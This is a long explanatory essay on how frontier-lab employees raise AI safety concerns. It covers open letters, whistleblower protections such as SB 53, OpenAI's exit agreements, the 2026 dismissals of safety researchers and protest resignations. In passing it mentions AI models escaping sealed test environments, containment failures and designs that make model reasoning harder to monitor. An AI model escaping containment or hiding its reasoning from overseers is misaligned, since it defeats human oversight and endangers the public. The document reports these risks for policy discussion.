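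Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Anthropic cited its own research on AI systems that help build their successors. OpenAI expected that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", and Sam Altman told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording. Meta's leaders were divided. Its chief scientist signed the letter, and on the same day Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

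The mild wording was deliberate. Mowshowitz admired it because people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether the time to act had come. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. He welcomed the letter but called it soft-pedalling, and would have asked for the option to *stop* before automated research accelerated out of control. Mowshowitz preferred that version too, but thought it would have lost many signatories.

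Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected more bluntly: "It is their company. They could just stop." This is a fair criticism of Amodei, who signed as an employee but has the authority to delay a model and used it four months later. It applies less to a researcher who controls only their own work.

A reader of Mowshowitz's essay argued that staff letters work when they put pressure on managers, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and that this letter was aimed at a government with no reason to listen. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, had found such letters very useful because officials know they don't understand the subject and want credible people to give them political cover. Both may be right, since a letter can make it easier for politicians to act if they already want to, even if it gives the others no reason to.

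It is hard to tell whether the letter influenced the companies. OpenAI and Amodei both used the word "pacing" in the titles of major announcements over the next two months, but Amodei had signed the letter and OpenAI had helped write it. Because both supported the letter before it was published, their announcements are not evidence that they gave in to it.

### Waiting for someone else to speak

Speaking out alone is much riskier than speaking out in a crowd. If a company is willing to punish two critics and no more, each critic has a 40 percent chance of being punished when five people speak out, but only a 0.2 percent chance when a thousand do. Everyone therefore has a reason to wait for the others, and many people at a lab can be worried without saying so in public.

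In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much a group's behavior can depend on one person. Suppose ten researchers all want to speak out. The first will do it alone, the second will join once one person has spoken, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If the second researcher instead waits for two others, only the first speaks. An outsider would then conclude that the other nine are content, even though they still want to speak out.

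An open letter avoids this problem if its organisers collect names privately and publish them together. Each of the ten can then agree to sign if enough others do, and the cautious second researcher no longer holds back the rest. The pacing letter seems to have worked this way, as 82 percent of its eventual signatories were on the list by the end of the first day. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. Even so, nearly a quarter of the first-day signatories withheld their names.

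One person speaking at the right moment can also end hesitation. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. A day later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

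Critics could hardly dismiss Hubinger as disgruntled, as they can someone who has quit, because he was still in charge of the work. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) found that members of Congress responded more broadly than they had to earlier warnings from lab employees. Democrats led the calls for new rules, and a few Republicans joined them, including Senator Ted Cruz, who was already working on a bill. But Hubinger had less to fear than most of his colleagues, because he was senior and his chief executive had signed the pacing letter. The two reports name no other serving employee who joined him, so they show one influential person quickly ending his silence, but not yet a wider movement among staff.

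### Would a dozen respected researchers make a difference?

Before these events, alignment researchers inside and outside the labs had debated what would happen if a small group went further and publicly asked everyone, including their own employer, to stop. Supporters thought even twelve respected people at one lab would gradually change what their colleagues, and eventually the lab's leaders, felt able to say. They also thought silence misled the public. When a safety researcher gives a cheerful interview about technical progress, listeners may assume that the scientists have the danger under control. Some elected officials also take the silence as a sign that the labs don't really believe their own warnings.

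A sceptic who worked at one of the labs doubted that more than 50 employees would sign such a statement, or that it would add much to the warnings some of the field's most famous scientists had already issued. He thought a researcher could achieve more by writing an internal memo or persuading the people who make a particular technical decision. He feared that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them on matters where they had some influence. He was less worried that the company would fire anyone.

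Supporters answered that internal influence is worth little if people have to stay quiet to keep it. One former lab employee recalled being vaguely afraid to speak publicly, even when he hardly cared about keeping the job. In his experience, most people were reacting to what everyone else seemed to think, so a few people speaking honestly could change a lot.

The pacing letter attracted far more than 50 signatures, but its signatories asked for something milder, so it doesn't settle the argument. Hubinger's statement is better evidence for the supporters. Well-known outsiders had been saying for years that AI might kill everyone, yet politicians took more notice when someone still doing the work agreed. His statement is weaker evidence about what happens inside a company. Amodei called for a slower pace three days after Hubinger's post, but he gave other reasons, and nobody has shown that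 either man's words changed a decision about a model. On this evidence, a dozen such researchers would probably influence politicians and hesitant colleagues before they influenced their own managers. The sceptic's worry about losing influence applies mainly to people who have some, so a junior researcher whom no senior manager consults has less to lose by speaking.

### Which demands succeed

| Demand | Result |
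|---|---|
| End Google's work on Project Maven (2018) | Google let the contract lapse |
| Promise not to build AI for weapons (2018) | Google promised, then withdrew the pledge in 2025 |
| Refuse the Pentagon's terms (2026) | OpenAI and Google both signed agreements |
| Remove DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism (2026) | Google removed it for new staff and is considering the rest |
| Develop tools for pacing AI (2026) | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the request, which committed them to nothing |

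Staff have done best when they wanted one specific thing that managers could grant with little loss to the company and without a rival's cooperation. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees' leverage had always come from making a controversial project too expensive to be worth continuing. Staff can do that much more easily with one contract than with the speed of the whole company.

Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose each researcher who leaves costs the company $5 million in lost work and recruitment. If 20 people threaten to go, the company could lose $100 million, which is ample reason to give up a $10 million contract. But if delaying its next model costs $500 million a week, the same threat would justify a delay of less than a day and a half. At Anthropic, 546 people signed the pacing letter on its first day, but the chief executive signed it too, and signing took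 far less commitment than resigning would. Even if all 546 were ready to resign, their threat would justify a delay of only about five and a half weeks.

Competition further weakens the threat as a way to slow the field. Researchers can credibly threaten to leave because a rival would hire them, but the rival would then go faster. A walkout would slow the whole industry only if people at several labs stopped work at once and didn't join one another's companies. Sofia Liguori, who was part of DeepMind's union drive before she resigned in October, has imagined a joint strike by the people who maintain Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT. She thinks the companies could not withstand one but doesn't believe a strike is close.

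## Raising concerns and whistleblowing

An employee who can't win colleagues' support can still report what they know. One researcher's departure barely slows a company of thousands, but revealing a single test result that managers have kept from the directors could be enough to stop a release.

Reporting a danger carries a personal risk, and the law removes only part of it. A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. Whether a report qualifies depends on who makes it, what it concerns and who receives it.

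### Six places to take a concern

The routes below are listed from least to most exposed. The third column applies to a safety researcher at a Californian lab who has good reason to fear a catastrophe, because California's SB 53 protects that person best.

| Route | Who hears the concern | Protection under SB 53 | What it can set in motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | The employee's boss or an executive above | Yes | A repair, more tests or a delay |
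| Internal hotline | Compliance or legal staff | Yes | An internal investigation |
| Board | Directors or their safety committee | Probably, though the law doesn't name directors | An order to managers, or a new chief executive |
| Regulator | California's attorney general or a federal agency | Yes | Demands for documents, a lawsuit, a fine |
| Legislator | A member of Congress or a state legislature | Unclear | A public letter, a hearing, a new law |
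| Press | A journalist, then everyone | No | Public pressure, sometimes within days |

Employees can raise a concern with a manager without breaching confidentiality, and the manager can act the same day but may also refuse. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. Twenty House Democrats described this exchange in a letter, citing The New York Times. Constantin (2026) covers the letter in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

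Even when a hotline report is anonymous, its contents can help managers work out who made it. If only six people saw a test result, an anonymous report about it leaves managers with six suspects. In August 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked OpenAI how staff were using its new safety hotline and how the company followed up on reports, according to CapEdge. A company could publish yearly figures on both without exposing anyone.

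Directors can overrule everyone below them, but they need evidence. Ilya Sutskever gave OpenAI directors 52 pages of it in 2023, then changed sides within days of the board acting on it. An employee who goes to a director relies on that person's discretion and nerve.

A regulator can force a company to hand over documents. A legislator can raise a concern in public without naming the person who brought it, but may have no power to get an answer. The twenty House Democrats, who were in the minority, put 11 sets of questions to Sam Altman on 29 October 2026 and asked for replies by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published any replies. The Democrats also urged the company to keep its training pause until it had independent oversight, although by OpenAI's account the pause had ended four weeks earlier.

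Going to journalists brings employees the most attention and the least legal protection. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, technology executives tend to support a safety or ethics team for a while, then lose interest as commercial pressure grows and cut its funding, until some of its members go to a reporter or publish a letter.

### Dangers that break no law

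American whistleblower law grew out of financial scandals. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act, which followed the 2008 financial crisis. Such laws generally protect private-sector employees who report particular kinds of wrongdoing. But a company that trains a model it can't reliably control may not be breaking any law, so a researcher who warns about it may not be protected.

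The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if no one has broken a law. A government scientist who tested a frontier model could therefore safely report a danger that the company researcher who built it could not. Sayidali and colleagues note that most state laws protect only reports of illegality, with New York as an exception.

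Securities law offers employees a partial workaround. If a company tells investors that it monitors every test and an employee knows that it doesn't, the employee can report a possible fraud instead of a dangerous model. Frances Haugen did something similar in 2021, when she complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that Facebook had misled its investors about harm on its platforms. Since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has protected its staff when they report suspected shareholder fraud to a manager, a federal agency or a member of Congress. This approach works only if the company has misled investors. Anthropic's share filing states that its models have met the threshold for greatly accelerated AI development, so an employee can't accuse the company of hiding that.

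### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024 OpenAI had a more direct way to keep former employees quiet. It paid staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its profits. Staff earned, or vested, these units over several years, and vested pay normally belongs to the employee for good. But OpenAI's legal documents allowed it to cancel the vested units of people who left without signing a release. It could also exclude former employees from the occasional opportunities to sell their units.

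The release contained a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Signatories could not reveal that the agreement existed, so the public could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing was content or had signed. In two cases that Vox examined, people had seven days to decide whether to sign.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. He expected to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity, but he would be free to warn the public about the technology he had helped build.

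Vox revealed the terms on 17 May. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity and bore his signature. On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their units and released them from the promise, except where the company had made a matching promise to them.

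Press coverage rarely has such a clear effect. OpenAI changed a written rule after the reports appeared, and Altman was openly responding to them. But the company said it had never carried out the threat it gave up. Former employees also still had to keep its technical secrets, so they could call OpenAI reckless but might not be allowed to publish the test result that had convinced them.

Other companies besides OpenAI used such clauses. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some departing staff had signed non-disparagement agreements. It told them they could disclose the agreements, and promised not to enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. Google DeepMind kept its lifetime ban on criticism until staff petitioned against it in 2026.

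### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories objected that sweeping secrecy terms in their contracts kept them from speaking openly about the risks. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were no help, because many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

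- A company will not make or enforce agreements that prohibit criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
- It will set up an anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It will let them raise concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

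A company that accepted the letter's principles would mostly have to tolerate embarrassment, but the fourth would also require it to tolerate the loss of secrets. The letter leaves open who decides that other processes for raising concerns have failed. An employee may think that managers ignored a warning when they had looked into it and disagreed. If that employee publishes details of a model's design, the company cannot make them secret again. The signatories partly met this objection by accepting that people should first use an adequate confidential process where one exists, which gives companies a good reason to create one.

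The letter described no specific incident, so readers had to take the danger largely on trust. OpenAI replied that it already had a hotline and welcomed debate.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that the company used illegal agreements. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to report possible violations to the agency, which can pay them 10 to 30 percent of any large penalty that results. According to the complaint, OpenAI's agreements required staff to give up their right to these payments and to get the company's consent before disclosing information to the authorities. OpenAI responded that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. Whistleblower Network News reported that five senators led by Brian Schatz then asked Altman about agreements that might have kept employees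 from reporting risks to regulators. No public penalty appears to have followed.

These complaints changed what OpenAI could make departing employees sign and gave legislators a well-documented example when they wrote new laws. There is no sign that they changed a decision about a model. The gap in federal law that the 13 signatories described was still open two years later.

### What California's SB 53 protects

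SB 53's whistleblower section applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which include serious harm and some cases where a model deceives its developer. Most of a lab's staff don't have this responsibility, and the section doesn't mention contractors.

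The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken one of SB 53's other rules, such as its duty to follow its own published safety framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with certain weapons, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight.

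The employee can take this information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and tell officers and directors about reports at least every quarter, except for any officer or director the report accuses.

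An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. They must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can award the employee's legal fees if they win.

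Suppose an engineer in San Francisco runs cybersecurity tests at a large lab. She discovers that a model has been reaching the internet from an environment that was supposed to be sealed, and that nobody monitors these tests. Based on the test results, she reasonably believes that the next model could shut down a regional power network on its own and cause deaths in hospitals.

| What she does | Does SB 53 protect her? |
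|---|---|
| Tells her manager | Yes |
| Uses the anonymous channel | Yes |
| Reports to the attorney general | Yes |
| Sends the test records to METR | No, because an outside evaluator is not on the list |
| Gives them to a journalist | No |
| Posts a warning online without any records | No |

Small changes to the facts alter the answers. If she worked on billing and came across the records by chance, the section would not cover her. If she expected another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt and the damage was small, the danger would fall far short of the law's definition. But she would still be protected if the company had promised in its published framework to monitor such tests, because she would be reporting a breach of SB 53.

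Because of this second ground, the wording of a company's framework matters to its staff. If a lab promises in writing to monitor every test, hundreds of people have something definite to report if a test goes unmonitored, whereas a promise of "appropriate oversight" gives them very little to report.

SB 53 also forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making these reports, but it does not by itself forbid contracts in which they promise never to criticise the company in public.

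### Proposals in Congress and rules in Europe

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people at AI companies who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, whether they report it inside the company or to the government. The danger would not have to involve a minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, call it the most robust proposal so far. They argue that courts have applied the same standard to government workers for decades without waiting for a catastrophe.

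The bill would also keep companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so this gave the idea its best chance of a vote. In August the original bill and the amendment were both still proposals, and Congress drops many amendments from the defence bill before it becomes law.

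An engineer who foresaw the Hugging Face attack would have had a much easier case under Grassley's standard than under SB 53, because she would have needed to show a real and specific danger to the public, but not that more than 50 people might die.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Duties this broad make it more likely that a dangerous practice also breaks the law. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of such breaches. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported.

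People can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. The company must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The European AI Office, which supervises these models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. The directive also protects people who go public in some cases, for example when the authorities failed to act in time or the person reasonably feared an imminent danger to the public. A researcher in San Francisco can use the AI Office's channel, but European law probably would not protect their job.

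Google DeepMind's London staff are outside the EU, but British law already covers reports that somebody's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if nobody is breaking the law. It also voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. On this point, the London staff are better protected than most of their American colleagues.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, only after the scandal over its exit agreements. The policy provides an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may go to government agencies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies it graded that had published its whistleblowing policy in full.

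Anthropic's safety policy was more specific about catastrophic risk. From October 2024 it let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns. Google and Meta have general codes of conduct that ban retaliation against people who report misconduct. These codes work well for bribery or harassment, but an employee who believes that a lawful and properly approved training run is too dangerous has no obvious misconduct to report.

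All these promises depend on the company being honest about why it dismissed someone. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and three of its safety researchers gave very different accounts of the reasons for dismissal.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation (recounted the same day in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). They were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases and, by the three researchers' account, coined the term "pacing".

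The trouble seems to have started with a leak to The Information, which published an article on 1 September about the design of Astra. The design was said to improve performance while making the model's reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI set out to find the source. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which retells a later Wall Street Journal report, security staff called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The staff reportedly found conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, in which someone had turned on disappearing messages.

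OpenAI said of the three safety researchers it fired that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three and denied that the company fires anyone for raising concerns. But OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

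Each of the three gave a different explanation. Korbak was told in person, with nothing in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). He believed he had followed the existing rules, which OpenAI was still working out.

Wang's stated offence was reading an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access to the account for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't, and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. She opened a sensitive one by mistake and says she told the executive within minutes.

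Balesni had been trying to get several companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody can monitor, which would have been hard to do without talking to people outside OpenAI. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni published on 8 October, says he worked with the knowledge of board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

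All three deny being The Information's source and point out that the article hurt their efforts to limit such designs across the industry. This is reasonable, since a leak about a design that improves performance might encourage rivals to copy it.

Neither side disputes that OpenAI dismissed the researchers, that Korbak's job included dealing with METR, or that Wang had access to the executive's email. They disagree about whether the researchers broke a clear rule and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals. OpenAI may have looked for a leak, failed to prove who was responsible, and dismissed people for other things it found along the way. That guess would fit much of what both sides have said, but nobody outside the company has seen the evidence, and no independent body is known to have reviewed it.

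An outsider testing for retaliation would want to know how OpenAI treats people who do the same things but have no record of criticism. The company's explanation looks weak if product managers also use disappearing messages with outside contacts and keep their jobs, and much stronger if it has dismissed some of them too. The twenty House Democrats sought part of this information when they asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

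### Earlier disputes

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. He replied that he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. By his account, he had also written a memo criticising the company's cybersecurity and had refused to sign the staff letter that brought Altman back in 2023. *OpenAI #8*, a commentary from that June, warned that this was only his side but noted that OpenAI had not answered it in more than a week.

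In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI policy exec who opposed chatbot’s “adult mode” reportedly fired*, reports that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, an accusation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI denied that her dismissal was connected to the concerns she had raised.

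In all these cases, the company gave a reason that would justify dismissal if true, and the employee had recently been inconvenient to the company. Several such cases at one company are more worrying than one, but they do not prove a pattern of retaliation. Safety staff often talk to outsiders and raise objections, so many legitimate dismissals would look the same. Even without proof, employees may keep quiet if they think it might happen to them.

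### Secrets and outside evaluators

OpenAI has good reasons to guard its information. A detailed account of how it trains a model could help a less careful rival catch up, and stolen weights would let thieves use the model without safeguards. Weeks before the dismissals, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI was arrested on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. After that, the security team could not responsibly ignore secret chats about model designs.

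Outside evaluators depend on employees who will explain things that no document makes clear. OpenAI chose Korbak to do this in an investigation with few settled rules, and still dismissed him over how he did it. A colleague who takes over such a job now has reason to answer each question as narrowly as possible. Korbak et al. wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They are not neutral, but the fear would be a sensible response to what those colleagues had seen.

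The three also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI kept working with METR and named it as one of its embedded evaluators in November.

SB 53 probably wouldn't have helped them much. All three seem to have had jobs it covers, and some of Balesni's discussions with executives might count as protected reports, but messages to METR or Greenblatt would not. Even if a court found that Balesni's internal warnings had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI could try to prove that it would have dismissed him for the outside messages anyway. An employee who reports a worry internally and also raises it outside the company therefore risks weakening the protection for the internal report.

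Legislators could close part of this gap by letting approved evaluators receive protected disclosures. The evaluators would have to keep trade secrets, as regulators do, so the company would lose little. Until then, the company can reduce the danger by writing down which employees may speak to an evaluator, what they may share and who settles doubtful cases, as Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to do. Employees also have reason to want a record, because self-deleting messages hide secrets from the company's security team but also destroy the evidence that innocent researchers would need to defend themselves.

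## Resigning in protest, and the case for staying

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Other worried people have left frontier labs by choice, and several have explained publicly why.

A single resignation takes little skill away from a company with thousands of staff, but losing a whole team can hurt it. The group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic included people who had led the work on GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model. OpenAI still released ChatGPT less than two years after they left.

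A resignation is usually more valuable as a warning. Someone who gives up a very well-paid job over the dangers of AI probably believes in them. Recruits who hear the warning may choose a different company. Leaving also makes it easier to speak. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk freely about the risks. But people who leave must still keep the company's secrets, and what they know soon goes out of date.

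People who leave can also start new organizations, as Anthropic's founders did when they built a competitor. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research on language models at OpenAI, also left in 2021 and started a non-profit research centre. METR, which grew out of that centre, proposed the idea of frontier safety policies and now has six people working inside Anthropic. Christiano's quiet exit may have done more to open the labs to outsiders than any public resignation.

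These departures leave fewer worried people inside. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees fear a catastrophe, and 50 of them resign. If only 5 percent of their replacements share the fear, the company now has about 52 worried employees. Those who stayed will find it harder to gather signatures for a petition or threaten a walkout. If the most outspoken left first, the objections managers hear will fall even more sharply than the number of worried employees.

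### The main departures

| Who left | Role | Stated reason | Shares | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven OpenAI staff, 2021 | Leaders in research, policy and safety | Differences over safety, among others | At least one still owns OpenAI shares | They founded Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever, May 2024 | OpenAI's chief scientist | A new project; he praised OpenAI's leaders | Kept a stake worth billions | He founded another AI company |
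| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team | Safety had lost out to products | Not public | OpenAI dissolved the team; he joined Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage, October 2024 | OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI | Wanted independence and freedom to publish | Not public | OpenAI dissolved his team |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Head of safeguards research at Anthropic | A world "in peril" and pressure to set values aside | Not public | No known change |
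| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher at Anthropic | The race to self-improving AI | Gave up his Anthropic shares, kept OpenAI's | Dozens of members of Congress called for action |

Not all of these resignations were protests. Sutskever had voted to remove Sam Altman six months earlier, but he wrote in his farewell message that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. He also gave up little money by leaving, since he already had $4 billion of vested OpenAI shares in 2023, according to The Information. Leike was much more critical, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who moved to Anthropic that August to focus on alignment, explicitly denied that OpenAI had failed to support such work.

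Sharma's letter was harder to act on. In the passages quoted in Armageddon Prose's *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns*, he wrote of "a whole series of interconnected crises", only some of them related to AI, and of how hard it was to let values govern actions. He planned to study poetry, and a manager who wanted to satisfy him would not have known which decision to change.

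The founding of Anthropic had by far the largest consequences, both good and bad. Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, which other companies then imitated, but its founders also added a competitor to the race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, going from two equally matched teams to three raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. To offset that increase, enmity, the model's measure of rivalry, would have to fall from 1 to about 0.67. The founders share many of OpenAI's stated fears, so one might have hoped for less rivalry, but Coxon told Mills that Anthropic sometimes seemed to have an "excessive paranoia of OpenAI" that helped justify pushing ahead.

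The founders' absence may also have weakened OpenAI's board in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman with almost no allies among senior staff. If Amodei and his colleagues had stayed, the board might have had a successor whom some of the researchers would follow. Or they might have lost the same argument two years earlier. Nobody can know, but the exit should be judged by its possible effect on OpenAI as well as by what Anthropic became.

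### Did any policy change?

The clearest change came in May 2024, when press reports led OpenAI to drop the exit agreements that Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign.

OpenAI took two other steps after Leike left. It created the Safety and Security Committee later that month, and in August Altman said that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company, TIME reported. The original pledge was 20 percent for the Superalignment team alone. The new promise was easier to keep because "safety efforts" could also cover filters and routine testing. Five senators had asked about the pledge by then, and no public document ties either step to the resignations.

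Later in the month that Sharma left, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The company had surely begun working on the new policy before he left, so his departure did not provoke the change, but it did not delay it either.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage of training that does most to make a model capable, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He had never worked on a safety team. According to a Wall Street Journal interview republished by To Vima, he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts earnest. But he came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

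On Tuesday 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him adding that many executives chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes him asking other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

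The next day he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. This is consistent with his charge that neither company was acting responsibly only if he meant that joining the race was itself irresponsible, and his other remarks suggest that he did. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. This was a prediction based on incentives, not a report of a hidden fact, so a regulator would have had nothing to investigate.

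Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before any of their shares vest, so Coxon left two months too early to keep his. He has not said what they were worth. Giving them up countered the suspicion that he was advertising the power of Anthropic's models just before the company sold shares to the public. He still had a financial interest through his OpenAI shares, but he attacked both companies and wanted both to slow down, so it is hard to see how those shares would have tempted him to speak.

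He told TIME that he "definitely" regretted helping build the technology, in an interview that The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. At a minimum, he wanted the leading companies to agree not to use their powerful internal models to speed up the development of new ones. CTech reports a stronger proposal, a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities if nothing less would prevent a global race.

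### Congress and Amodei respond

The post had more than 150 million views within two days, Fortune (2026) reported. By then, three Anthropic safety researchers, Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, had publicly agreed with Coxon.

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, described proposals ranging from a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems to a special session and a new select committee. Many of the Democrats among them had 2027 in mind, when they hoped to control at least one chamber. Republican leaders, who controlled both, showed no urgency. The House had four working days left before the election, and the only related bill its speaker had scheduled was about data centres. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong, and told Solender that people who made such extreme predictions usually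 hurt their own credibility.

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and the heads of the other leading labs backed him within hours.

### What would have happened anyway

Much of what followed was already under way.

| Development | Before 8 September | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Both companies had halted some tests, and OpenAI some training | OpenAI's next pause followed a new containment failure |
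| Senate bill on catastrophic risks | Its sponsors had been at work since at least July | Ted Cruz promoted it on television |
| Bill to ban superintelligence | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had already prepared it | Sanders publicised it again |
| Calls for action in Congress | Came from a small number of members | Dozens joined in |
| OpenAI's support for slowing down | Its chief scientist argued for it on 6 September | Altman backed Amodei on 12 September |
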